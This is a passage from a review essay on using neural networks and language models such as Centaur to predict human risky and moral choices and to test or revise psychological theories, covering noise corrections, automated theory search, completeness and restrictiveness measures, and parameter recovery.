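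The comparison is a little unfair because the regressions received dominance as a ready-made feature and SHAP did not. When Plonsky and colleagues applied SHAP to BEAST-GB, it ranked the inputs based on BEAST highest. SHAP can show that a psychological concept matters if the concept is already among its inputs, but it is much less useful for discovering one. Cognitive models have an advantage as probes here, although they also depend on researchers having the right idea.

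### Guessing and noise

The pattern of less extreme choices suggested that the online workers were simply noisier. To test this, Thomas and colleagues took the laboratory network's prediction p and changed it in two steps. They first multiplied its log odds by a factor f between 0 and 1, which moves the probability towards one half:

ln[q/(1 − q)] = f × ln[p/(1 − p)]

They then assumed that a proportion g of people guess, choosing each gamble half of the time, while everyone else chooses according to q:

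P = 0.5g + (1 − g)q

The best fit to the choices13k training data was g = 0.276 and f = 0.624. On this account, 27.6% of the online workers guess, and the rest choose like the students but less consistently.

Suppose the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose gamble A. The odds are 19 to 1, with a logarithm of 2.94. Multiplying by 0.624 gives 1.84, which corresponds to a probability of 0.863. The final prediction is 0.5 × 0.276 + 0.724 × 0.863 ≈ 0.76, or 76%. A prediction of 60% would fall only to 55%, so the correction is largest when the network predicts near agreement.

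Under the softmax choice rule, the log odds of choosing A over B are η[V(A) − V(B)], so multiplying them by 0.624 is the same as reducing η by about 38% without changing the values. The noise model therefore assumes that students and online workers value gambles in the same way.

With these two parameters, the laboratory network's error fell from 2.69 to 1.49 on the online training problems and from 2.77 to 1.53 on the test problems. The correction closed about 70% of the gap to the best online network's test error of 1.00. After the correction, the average squared difference between the laboratory and online networks' predictions was 0.87, compared with 1.03 after the regression with all the theory-based features.

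The students' choices were as extreme as the laboratory network predicted. Moving the network's predictions towards 50% more than doubled its error on the 2018 laboratory problems, from 0.64 to 1.48. If the network had just been overconfident, this correction would have reduced its error on these problems, as it would on any dataset.

The improvement is less impressive compared with the random forest, which had an online error of 1.76 without using any online data. A random forest averages over many decision trees, which tends to make its predictions less extreme, so it may have transferred well for a similar reason. The noise model also doesn't show that 27.6% of the workers were guessers. Thomas and colleagues had only average choice proportions, which would be the same if every worker guessed on 27.6% of choices. Individual records could distinguish these possibilities, because a distinct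 group of guessers should choose dominated gambles about half of the time, while most other workers should rarely choose them.

### What this means for the mixture of theories

The clearest problem for the mixture of theories is its fixed probability that people choose a dominated gamble, which it learned from choices13k. This probability would be too high for the students in CPC15, so it doesn't describe people's choices in general.

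Guessing could also make a gamble's value appear to depend on the alternative. Suppose attentive people choose A over B 88% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. If each gamble has a fixed value, the softmax implies that they choose A over C 98% of the time, because the log odds add (2 + 2 = 4). Now suppose 27.6% of people guess. The three proportions become 78%, 78% and 85%. A softmax model with fixed values that fits the 78% figures has to predict 92% for A over C, which is too high. An unconstrained network can fit all three proportions, and so can a theory whose utility curve varies with context, even though nobody's values have changed. Part of the network's advantage in squared error could therefore come from guessing. Adding a guessing parameter to expected utility theory and prospect theory and refitting them to choices13k would show how much.

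Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. It moves proportions towards one half but never past it, so it doesn't change which gamble the majority prefers. Yet the unconstrained network also predicted the majority's choice more often than expected utility theory did. Fitting the guesses may have distorted the theory's learned utility curve and made some of its predictions wrong. But it seems more likely that at least some of the context effect is real, though its size is much less certain.

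Peterson and colleagues also tested their models on choices from Prolific, a different online recruitment service. This makes it less likely that the results are peculiar to Mechanical Turk, although people on both services answer from home for small payments. The laboratory data are also not obviously the better standard. Thomas and colleagues point out that laboratory participants often fail to follow instructions too, and that Mechanical Turk workers did better than them on an attention check in one comparison. Their noise model treats the laboratory students' choices as clean and the workers' choices as a corrupted version, but the evidence shows only that the workers were noisier than the students. The students, who came from two universities and played for larger sums, might have been unusually careful.

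The original researchers don't seem to have responded to the noise model directly. Reichman and colleagues, two of whom worked with Peterson on both choices13k and the mixture of theories, describe the difference between the datasets as a tradeoff between many responses per problem (CPC15) and many problems (choices13k), and consider the best balance an open question. But collecting more responses per problem would only reduce sampling noise. If a quarter of people guess, asking 1,000 people instead of 16 would measure the proportion choosing each option more precisely, but the guesses would still pull that proportion toward one half.

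Plonsky and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, come closer to an answer. They acknowledge that models can predict well in one experimental setting and poorly in another, and they tested BEAST-GB on experiments left out of its training. On the problems that had also appeared in the other experiments, its error was 10% lower than the error from assuming that people would choose as they had in those experiments. This is good evidence that a model can learn tendencies that carry over between groups of people. But the model was trained on 14 experiments at once, so the result supports training on several sources more than it supports conclusions drawn from choices13k alone.

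### Separating preferences from inattention

An explanation with high fidelity and high accuracy may still not describe what people want. The online network predicts the online workers' choices accurately, and a cognitive model could match its predictions closely. But a prediction of 76% has to mean a fairly weak preference in a model with only a utility curve and η, while in a model with a guessing parameter it can mean a strong preference among the people who were paying attention. This difference matters to anyone who wants to act on people's preferences, including developers who train reward models on the answers of tired or hurried annotators.

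A good probe can therefore reveal that a network has learned inattention, or the habits of one group of respondents, but only if the cognitive model has parameters for them. Data from a second group also helps, because researchers can fit a single cognitive model to both groups, first letting only the noise parameters differ and then the values as well. For CPC15 and choices13k, differences in noise explained most of the gap. The remaining 0.53 between the corrected laboratory network and the best online one could reflect different preferences or the shorter online procedure, in which people faced each problem for two blocks of five choices instead of five blocks.

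## Can language models replace the task-specific network and find the missing theory?

Scientific regret minimization needs an accurate neural choice predictor, and training one takes a lot of data. Agrawal and colleagues had 15 million moral decisions, and Peterson and colleagues had almost 10,000 pairs of gambles. Few experiments are that large. A language model trained on many experiments at once might make accurate predictions for the smaller ones. A second language model might then replace the theorist in working out what the errors have in common.

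### One network for 160 experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur from Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments that they had rewritten as plain text, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each text gives the instructions and then one participant's whole session, including what the person saw, chose and learned afterwards. They trained Centaur to predict only the choices, not the surrounding text. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to about 0.15% of the original number.

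On participants held out from training, Centaur's average error (negative log-likelihood per choice) was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for cognitive models designed for the particular experiments. Centaur therefore typically assigned a probability of about 0.64 (exp(−0.44)) to the option a person chose, while the cognitive models assigned it about 0.57. Centaur also had a lower error than a cognitive model (0.51 against 0.61) on a familiar task with a new cover story, in which magic carpets replaced spaceships.

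These comparisons favour Centaur in one respect. Each cognitive model used the same parameter values for everybody, while Centaur's input includes the person's earlier choices, which contain information about their habits. In one experiment, even the original Llama had a lower error than the cognitive model (0.15 against 0.19), according to figures that Oh and Gobet list. Fitting the cognitive models to each person would be a fairer test.

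### Choosing between products

Binz and colleagues used that experiment to show how Centaur can improve a theory. Participants decided which of two fictitious products was better after seeing which of four experts approved of each one. The experts had validities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. Validity is the probability that, when an expert approves of only one product, that product is the better one.

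The weighted-additive strategy adds up the approvals for each product, weighting each one by the expert's validity. Equal weighting counts the approvals. Take-the-best finds the most valid expert who approves of only one product, chooses that product and ignores everyone else. Suppose the 90% expert approves only of product A, the 70% and 60% experts approve only of product B, and the 80% expert approves of both. The weighted-additive strategy favours B because 0.7 + 0.6 is more than 0.9. Equal weighting also favours B, but take-the-best favours A.

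Binz and colleagues wrote all three strategies as weighted sums and put the totals through a softmax. For take-the-best, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones, so less valid experts can never outweigh a more valid one.

To find a new explanation of the participants' choices, they asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in text before answering. It suggested, among other things, that people choose the product with more approvals and consult the most valid expert only to break ties. This rule fitted better than the three standard strategies but much worse than Centaur (AIC 181.7 versus 72.5).

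AIC, the Akaike information criterion, measures how well a model fits while penalising it for adjustable parameters:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to all the observed choices together. Lower values are better, and an extra parameter is worthwhile only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

The researchers then looked at the ten choices where the tie-breaking rule lost most to Centaur. In all of them, somebody had chosen a product with fewer approvals but with the support of a more valid expert, like product A in the example. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a blend:

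V = σ × (take-the-best total) + (1 − σ) × (number of approvals)

The parameter σ lies between 0 and 1. At σ = 0.8, product A has a value of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.6, and product B has a value of 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.3. With η = 5, the blend gives A a 0.82 probability of being chosen, while the tie-breaking rule gives A less than 0.01. The blend's AIC was 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

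Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine heuristics instead of following a weighted-additive strategy. But the table shows that this blend is itself a weighted sum of approvals. The weights are rescaled so that the best expert always has a weight of 1, which changes only η.

| Strategy | 90% expert | 80% expert | 70% expert | 60% expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
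| Weighted-additive, as tested | 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Take-the-best | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Blend with σ = 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds weights | 1 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The bottom row weights each expert by ln[v/(1 − v)], where v is the expert's validity. This rule is ideal if the experts err independently, and *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) uses it as the standard of good performance in a similar experiment. The weighted-additive strategy that Binz and colleagues tested used v itself, which would give a weight of 0.5 to an expert who does no better than chance. The blend can come very close to the ideal weights, so its success might mean that people weigh the experts roughly as they should. Fitting a model with the log-odds weights, and η as its only free parameter, would test this.

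The case study also used data from very few people. To avoid testing Centaur on its own training data, the researchers used only held-out participants, a tenth of a group of fewer than 100. Centaur's error on this task was about 0.06 per choice, so an AIC of 72.5 implies about 600 choices, or six or seven people making 96 choices each. The researchers used these choices both to find the flaw in the tie-breaking rule and to score the correction. They could have compared the blend with the older strategies on the remaining participants, whose data had been used only to train Centaur.

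### Automating the revision

In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz and three other researchers handed the search for a pattern to a language model as well. They describe the usual way of finding one as the "method of staring". Their procedure starts with one of the three standard strategies, written as a short computer program, and works as follows:

1. Fit the program's parameters to each participant's choices.
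2. For each choice, calculate the program's error, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the option the person chose. Subtract Centaur's error on the same choice.
3. Select every choice where the difference is at least 0.05.
4. Give these choices and the program's code to Qwen3-32B, a language model trained to reason, and ask for an improved program.
5. Refit the new program and repeat, for five rounds in total.

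The threshold for selecting a choice is low. If Centaur gives the chosen option a probability of 0.95 and the program gives it 0.90, their errors are 0.051 and 0.105, and the procedure selects that choice.

The researchers ran this ten times from each starting strategy. The final programs had an average AIC of 80.7 (standard deviation 17), and the best had 71.7. The best result matched the human revision, but a typical run fell somewhat short of Centaur's 72.5. One of the best programs gave extra weight to the most valid expert, much as the blend does.

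This is a promising result on one simple task, and the researchers call it a first proof of concept. Each product has only four yes-or-no ratings, and Qwen3's training data presumably included decades of research on these heuristics. The researchers also compared the 30 programs on the same choices that had guided the revisions, and picking the best of 30 this way inflates its score. Qwen3 was told to return only code, so a person still has to work out what the new program means psychologically.

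Selecting only the choices that the program predicts worse than Centaur could cause trouble on noisier tasks. Suppose people choose an option 90% of the time, the program correctly predicts 0.90, and Centaur overconfidently predicts 0.96. Whenever somebody chooses the popular option, the program's error is larger by ln(0.96/0.90) ≈ 0.065, so the procedure selects that choice as a failure. But the program's average error is lower, at 0.325 against Centaur's 0.359, because Centaur's error is much larger on the other 10% of choices. The procedure would give Qwen3 only the program's apparent failures, and Qwen3 might revise a theory that was already right. The researchers suggest that harder tasks may need positive examples too. Ranking cases by the gap between the two predictions, as Agrawal and colleagues did, would at least not depend on which option one person happened to choose.

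### Language models that state reasons

A language model can also predict choices and explain them in the same answer. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) described the gambles from choices13k in words and asked a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to estimate how many people would choose each one. In one problem, option A was a sure $27 and option B offered a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. About 71% of people chose B.

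They trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn more reward more likely. For each problem, the model wrote 12 answers, each with step-by-step reasoning followed by a prediction. The reward was

R = 1 − |predicted proportion − observed proportion|

plus up to 0.5 for the right format. A prediction of 60% for option B would therefore earn 0.89 before the format bonus. Training favoured answers that scored above the average of the 12. The reward did not depend on which reasons the model gave, so training could favour a reason only if it tended to come with better predictions.

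On new problems, the average squared error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0148. Training the same model to predict the proportions directly, without reasoning, gave similar errors (0.0144 and 0.0155 for two versions). The researchers quote a lower error, 0.0113, for the mixture of theories. The reasoning consisted mostly of expected-value calculations and mentions of risk aversion, with some references to loss aversion and a preference for certainty.

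To test whether the reasoning affected the predictions, Zhu and colleagues removed the final numerical predictions from it and swapped it between the trained model and the original one. The original model's error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212 when it was given the trained model's reasoning, and the trained model's error rose from 0.0148 to 0.0695 when it was given the original model's. Reasoning from the models trained without it did not help the original model. This is strong evidence that the text affects the predictions.

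It is much weaker evidence that the psychological reasons in the text matter. The reasoning often ended with a conclusion about what people would choose, such as "most people will prefer B", and that conclusion alone could improve the other model's answer. Deleting only the mention of risk aversion, or replacing it with a different bias, would better test whether that reason matters.

In an experiment with artificial data, choices depended only on how many possible outcomes each gamble had, with simpler gambles being more popular. The model learned to predict these choices almost perfectly, scoring about 0.97 out of 1. Yet complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th among the concepts mentioned most often in its reasoning. Several concepts that had no part in producing the choices were still mentioned more often, probably because the prompt still asked about human psychology. How often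 a model mentions a reason is therefore a poor measure of that reason's importance. This weakens the paper's suggestion that theorists should pay more attention to rational accounts of choice because expected value was mentioned so often.

The approach also depends on what the language model has already learned. A smaller model with 2 billion parameters rarely calculated expected values, and its error after reinforcement learning was 0.0526, compared with 0.0162 after direct training. Zhu and colleagues think that a model trained on text from before prospect theory probably would not have discovered the theory this way. The approach may be more useful for choosing among known ideas than for finding a missing one.

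### Do these models use the task or the choice history?

If a network predicts a person's choices mainly from their earlier choices, its advantage over a theory is weak evidence about how people respond to the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur outperformed cognitive models even when its input didn't describe any task. When they removed the choice history on other tasks, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from dependencies between successive choices.

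Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran similar tests on four tasks. Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four when the researchers deleted the instructions, and also when they replaced them with an order to always answer "J". It still beat the cognitive models on two tasks when it had only the sequence of past choices. Liu and Ding infer that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions.

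The false order is a weak test of this, because Centaur is meant to predict what participants will do, and the rest of the text showed them pressing other keys. A person who understood the order perfectly would also predict that participants would keep ignoring it. The cognitive models were also a weak comparison. The four tasks were those on which Centaur's published lead over them was largest, and on one task, about planting trees in two gardens, the cognitive model's error was 0.91, worse than the 0.69 from random guessing. Centaur did significantly worse in every altered condition than with the full text, so it was using at least some of what the researchers had removed.

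Oh and Gobet tested this more thoroughly, with eight smaller language models that they had trained on Psych-101. They separated the text into instructions, stimuli (what the person saw), feedback and past choices, and removed these in stages. To measure the damage, they compared each model's error E with that of random guessing among k options, which is ln k:

Retention = (ln k − E after removal) / (ln k − E with the full text)

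A retention of 1 means the model lost nothing, and 0 means it did no better than guessing. The averages below cover 27 experiments.

| What the model received | Retention |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Placeholders for stimuli and feedback | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

The placeholders kept the layout but removed the information, for instance by replacing a specific number of points with "some points". Adding them accounted for 75.7% of the total loss. Deleting the instructions accounted for only 12.5%, which agrees with Liu and Ding's finding that Centaur can do without them. The models evidently depended on what participants saw and were told, not just on their past choices.

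However, the 75.7% doesn't measure how much information the past choices contain, because the models had never encountered these placeholders in training. A model that merely lacked information could guess and get a retention of 0, so scores below 0 suggest that the altered text misled the models. A model trained from the start on past choices alone might do far better, as the reward-blind network of Fintz and colleagues did in the four-door game.

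The average also hides differences between tasks. Oh and Gobet confirm that past choices were enough for good predictions on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined. In Xie's later simulations, too, a fine-tuned LLaMA was barely affected when its input contained another participant's rewards. The models can therefore use a shortcut on some tasks and the stimuli on others, so researchers would need to repeat the test on the task they want to explain.

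Another test is to let the model play by itself, so that its history consists of its own choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur then often failed to behave like a person, even on tasks from its training data. In some runs of a task where the better option changed partway through, it never adapted. This could be because Centaur relies on past choices. When it predicts a real participant, the history soon shows that the person has switched, and Centaur can predict well by assuming they will repeat their recent choices. But when it plays alone, the history shows no switch unless Centaur makes one. Binz and colleagues had reported more human-like behaviour in their simulations, including a similar tendency to explore uncertain options, so the results seem to depend on the task and on what researchers measure.

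### Using such a model as a noise ceiling

Oh and Gobet propose these models as estimates of the noise ceiling, not as theories, but their eight models gave similar estimates only on familiar experiments. There, the typical probability that the best model gave to people's actual choices was about 3% higher than the worst model's (a gap of 0.028 in average error). On new experiments, it was about 28% higher (a gap of 0.244). Training on Psych-101 often did not make up for a model's smaller size. Only three of the 14 models that Oh and Gobet trained did better on the new experiments than a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without that training.

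Close agreement on average can also hide large differences on a single task. In the expert-ratings experiment, the eight models had errors of 0.08 or 0.09, while Centaur's was 0.06. On the 600 or so choices in the case study, an error of 0.08 corresponds to an AIC of about 96. If Binz and his co-authors had used one of the smaller models as the benchmark, the average automated program, with an AIC of 80.7, would have appeared much better than the benchmark, and they might have stopped looking for improvements too early.

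For an experiment similar to those in Psych-101, researchers can use a model like Centaur to show that a theory is incomplete, but a theory that matches the model may still be incomplete. The model is also an easy way to find choices worth studying in a small dataset, provided researchers first check that its predictions there depend on the stimuli. For a new kind of decision, even a large gap between the model and a theory could arise because the model's predictions are wrong. Researchers would need to collect new answers, ideally from many people facing the same choice, before revising the theory.

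## When does a close fit count as an explanation?

A network that predicts people better than a theory does shows that the theory is incomplete, but not how incomplete. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, measure this by placing the theory between a naive baseline and the best achievable prediction:

Completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

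In the Moral Machine data, guessing is wrong half the time, the starting theory of Agrawal and colleagues 24.4% of the time, and their network 23.2%. If nothing could beat the network, the theory's completeness (its share of the possible improvement over guessing) is 0.256/0.268 ≈ 96%. If the best achievable accuracy is instead the lookup table's inflated 0.804, completeness falls to 0.256/0.304 ≈ 84%. The true figure is probably in between.

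The share of the achievable improvement that a theory captures also depends on the baseline. A theory with only the characters' utilities already predicted 71.9% of decisions. With that theory rather than guessing as the baseline, the starting theory captures only 0.037/0.049 ≈ 76% of the achievable improvement.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and their co-authors applied the measure to 179 students in Zurich, who stated the sure amount they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries. Using each lottery's expected value as the prediction gave an average squared error of 103.81. Expected utility theory reduced this to 99.67, cumulative prospect theory to 67.38, and a table of average answers to 65.58. Expected utility theory was therefore 11% complete and prospect theory 95% complete. Most of prospect theory's remaining error comes from differences between students that no prediction based only on the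 lottery could capture.

These percentages depend on the dataset as well as the theory. One model of strategic reasoning was 68% complete on games without dominated options, but 97% complete on games where one option was much better against an opponent choosing at random.

### Theories that could have fitted anything

High completeness is more impressive if the theory could easily have failed. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measured how easily prospect theory could fail by fitting it to invented data. They generated 100 random sets of valuations for 25 of the lotteries, requiring only that each valuation lie between the lottery's two prizes and that better lotteries never get lower valuations. For each set, they divided prospect theory's error by the error of expected value. The average of these ratios is the theory's restrictiveness, which is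 0 for a theory that can fit everything and 1 for a theory that never beats expected value.

| Adjustable parts of the theory | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Utility curve only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Utility curve and one weighting parameter | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Two weighting parameters | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Utility curve and two weighting parameters | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The full theory closes 95% of the gap on real data, but it also closes 71% of the gap on random data, so its good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Removing the utility curve lowers the figure for real data by only 4 percentage points, to 91%, and the figure for random data by 20, to 51%. The simpler version's good fit is therefore harder to attribute to flexibility.

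Restrictiveness depends on which behaviours the researchers treat as conceivable. Small changes to how they generated the random valuations moved the full theory's score between 0.17 and 0.41. Deciding which behaviours are conceivable would be harder for moral dilemmas, which have no rule equivalent to people preferring more money to less. But researchers could train networks on several imaginary populations with odd moral preferences and fit the final Moral Machine theory to each of them. If the theory, with its 211 weights, fit those networks as well as it fits the real one, its fit to the real one would mean little.

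When a computer searches for the theory, the flexibility of the whole search matters. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, used the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write programs that predict valuations of lotteries. One version wrote its program without running any code, while the other could run code for up to 20 rounds. Completeness on human data was 0.988 without running code and 0.989 with it. But with 100 invented lotteries to learn from, restrictiveness was 0.328 without running code and 0.025 with it, so the version that ran code could fit almost any pattern. For the human data, both versions produced formulas that combine a utility curve with probability weighting, much like prospect theory. A very flexible search can therefore still return a simple formula. But if a language model revises a theory until it matches Centaur, as in *Automated scientific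 minimization of regret*, the match by itself is weak evidence for the revised theory.

A stricter test is to fix the parameters in advance. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, drew them from earlier research instead of fitting them to the lottery data. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, and expected utility theory, which had much less to begin with, kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, a rival theory, kept only 3%, so nearly all its success had come from fitting.

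### Different parameters, same choices

A theory can fit well with the wrong parameters. The table shows the probability of choosing the sure amount under two settings of a simplified prospect theory, in which a payoff x has utility x^α and people don't distort probabilities.

| Choice | α = 0.6, η = 0.2 | α = 0.8, η = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| $90, or an 80% chance of $100 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| $80, or a 50% chance of $100 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
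| $70, or a 30% chance of $100 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| $50, or a 10% chance of $100 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| $20, or a 50% chance of $100 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The settings describe quite different people. A 50% chance of $100 is worth about $31.50 to someone with α = 0.6 and about $42 to someone with α = 0.8. Yet the predictions for the first four choices are almost the same. This is called mimicry, and it happens here because the larger α makes all the utilities larger and the smaller η cancels most of the effect. *Toward Generalizable Estimation of Behavioral Models with Parameter Dependencies* attributes such problems to the choice rule acting on values that the utility curve has already transformed, which makes the best η depend on α.

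Choosing better test cases helps more than collecting more data. Researchers would need more than 5,000 answers to the $50 problem for the difference between the two settings to reach two standard errors, but only about 100 answers to the $20 problem. A network's output has no sampling noise, so in principle even a tiny difference could separate the settings. But the theory would have to match the network to within a percentage point, and few of the theories in earlier sections did.

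Sometimes different parameter values produce exactly the same predictions. Prospect theory multiplies the utility of every loss by a loss-aversion parameter λ, so if all the payoffs are losses, doubling λ and halving η leaves every prediction unchanged. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which fits prospect theory to language models, points this out. It also doesn't interpret λ when the fitted theory predicts at least 98% of a model's choices, because such regular choices barely constrain its value.

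### Recovery tests

Researchers can check for mimicry before interpreting any parameters. Parameter recovery, as *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses* describes it, has four steps:

1. Fit the theory to the real choices.
2. Use the fitted parameters to simulate new choices.
3. Fit the theory to the simulated choices.
4. Compare the new parameters with the ones that produced the simulation.

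If the two sets differ widely, the original estimates can't be trusted. With only the first four problems in the table, α would probably fail this test. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports a good result, a correlation of 0.948 between true and recovered learning rates across 200 simulated datasets. Recovery has been worse for prospect theory. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* describes a study by Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers in which loss aversion was hard to recover, partly because the curvature of utility for losses can have similar effects.

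Model recovery tests whether comparing theories by their fit can identify the one that produced the data. Researchers simulate choices from each theory, fit all the theories to each simulated dataset, and count how often the theory that produced the data wins. *The value of confidence* also reports the reverse probability, that a winning theory produced the data, which is what a researcher with real data needs to know. Suppose theory A wins on 90% of the datasets it produced, but also on 40% of the datasets that theory B produced. If the two theories were equally likely to begin with, a win for A means only a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 69% chance that A is right.

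Both tests assume that one of the candidate theories is true. They can't show that all the theories are wrong, or that a parameter measures something other than what its name suggests. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* argues that the same parameter can capture different psychological processes in different tasks.

For a probe, the simulation should also include the network. Researchers could simulate choices from a known theory, train a network on them, and check whether comparing theories against that network identifies the right one. This step is worthwhile because the network trained on the choices of Xie's simulated chooser was accurate but responded much less to rewards than the chooser did.

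### Three claims about a network

"The theory explains the network" can mean three things, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The theory matches the network's outputs on the tested cases | Small differences in predictions, judged against a baseline and rival theories |
| The theory matches the network's outputs on new cases | The same result on cases that played no part in building the theory, including some where rival theories disagree |
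| The network carries out the theory's calculation | Changes to the network's internal states that alter its output as the theory predicts |

A theory that closely matches choices in the tested cases may not match them in new ones, even when both sets of cases look ordinary. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes how Liang and Drew Fudenberg looked for games in which the level-1 model would predict people's choices poorly, after it had predicted them very well in existing experiments. They trained an algorithm to predict where the model would fail, generated new games of that kind, and had people play them. The model did poorly, although people's choices followed a consistent pattern that another theory could explain. The same search would be much easier with a neural network in place of people, because researchers can compare the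 network's predictions with the theory's on millions of invented cases.

Matching outputs, however many there are, cannot show that a network carries out a theory's calculation, because different calculations can give the same outputs. Suppose that, according to a theory, the network works out a separate value for each option and then compares the two. In the square-root example from the first section, with η = 0.62, the predicted probability of choosing a sure $50 over a 60% chance of $100 is 0.66, and for a sure $80 against the same gamble it is 0.86. To test the theory, researchers can run the network on a different problem that includes the sure $80, copy the activations that seem to represent its value, and insert them while the network processes the original problem. If the theory is right, the output should rise from 0.66 to about 0.86, even though the input still contains $50. If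 the output changes by some other amount, the activations matter but the theory is wrong about what they do.

A single success would be weak evidence, since a large network contains many activations and some may produce the right change by chance. The researchers would have to choose the activations using some pairs of problems and test them on others.

Researchers sometimes don't need such interventions. Peterson and colleagues built their version of expected utility theory to carry out the theory's calculation, and a plot almost completely describes what Ji-An and colleagues' one-unit networks do. Neither option is available for a large network that someone else has already trained.

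Binz and colleagues offered another kind of internal evidence for Centaur, showing that its activations predicted people's brain activity during a task better than the original Llama's did. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that this is only a correlation, since the activations and the brain could both reflect the structure of the task without processing it in the same way. They also note that Centaur's advantage over Llama shrinks in the deeper layers. Changing the activations would be more informative, because it would test what they contribute to Centaur's choices.

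### When no readable theory can be found

The theory may also be too hard to find. Reichman and colleagues argue this from the difference between proper and improper learning. A proper learner has to return a rule of a specified form, such as expected utility theory, while an improper learner can return anything that predicts well, such as a large network. Both receive random examples and must, with high probability, reach any chosen level of accuracy in a time that doesn't grow too quickly with the size of the problem.

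In Reichman and colleagues' example of the car buyers from the first section, an improper learner can use linear programming, a fast, standard method, to find weights that fit the examples. A proper learner has to list the features that count, which is the NP-hard problem. If researchers had a fast way to turn any accurate predictor into such a list, they could solve the NP-hard problem quickly by training a predictor and converting it. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved quickly. Reichman and colleagues add that deciding whether a classifier below a fixed size can fit a given dataset is also NP-hard.

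The argument covers only the worst case. Reichman and colleagues point out that some theories, including standard models of how people discount future rewards, are easy to learn in their proper form.

The argument also assumes random examples, but researchers with a network can choose their own. Suppose a network correctly predicts the car buyer's decision for every combination of 20 features. A researcher could start with a car that has all 20 and remove them one at a time, putting a feature back whenever its removal makes the network predict no purchase. The features left at the end all count, and their number is the buyer's threshold. The researcher could then test each removed feature by putting it in place of one of these. If the network still predicts a purchase, the removed feature counts too. The procedure needs at most 40 predictions.

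This doesn't refute the argument, because a network trained on ordinary cars may be wrong about a car with only three features, and the procedure would then return the wrong list or no consistent list. But it suggests that the difficulty often comes from the network's errors on unusual cases rather than from the conversion. Reichman and colleagues mention a similar result for finite automata, simple machines with a limited number of states, which an algorithm can learn efficiently if it chooses its own questions.

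### Does prediction amount to theory?

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms. Centaur proposes none, so in their view no improvement in its predictions could make it a unified theory of the mind. They also argue that Centaur could learn almost any regular data, including data that no person would produce. ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human thought, could not reproduce some results, such as better memory for long lists than for short ones.

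Orr and colleagues stress that Centaur has 70 billion parameters but learned from only 10 million choices. This comparison overstates the imbalance, because Binz and colleagues trained only the parameters they added to the model, which number about 0.15% of the 70 billion. There were still around ten trained parameters for every choice.

The complaint that Centaur could learn anything is about restrictiveness, and it applies more to the training procedure than to the trained network. After training, Centaur makes one definite prediction for each case, which many possible results would contradict. But it doesn't explain why people couldn't have behaved differently. If the people in its training data had remembered long lists better, Centaur would probably have predicted that instead.

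Requiring a mechanism would also exclude much more than Centaur. Prospect theory is a formula for choices, and few people would claim that gamblers calculate weighted utilities in their heads. Under this requirement, many of the cognitive models in earlier sections would also count as summaries of behaviour.

Ma and Peters considered the objection that modelling people with a network only replaces one black box with another. They reply that a network can find solutions that researchers would not have imagined, and that researchers can look inside it for ideas about how the brain produces behaviour. They think networks complement cognitive models rather than compete with them. This seems the strongest reply, because it doesn't require the network to be a theory. Agrawal and colleagues used a network to notice that people treat criminals differently from other humans, then confirmed the pattern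 in an experiment with new participants, so the evidence for it no longer depends on the network. Orr and colleagues acknowledge that the published paper on Centaur claims less than the preprint, which called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition.

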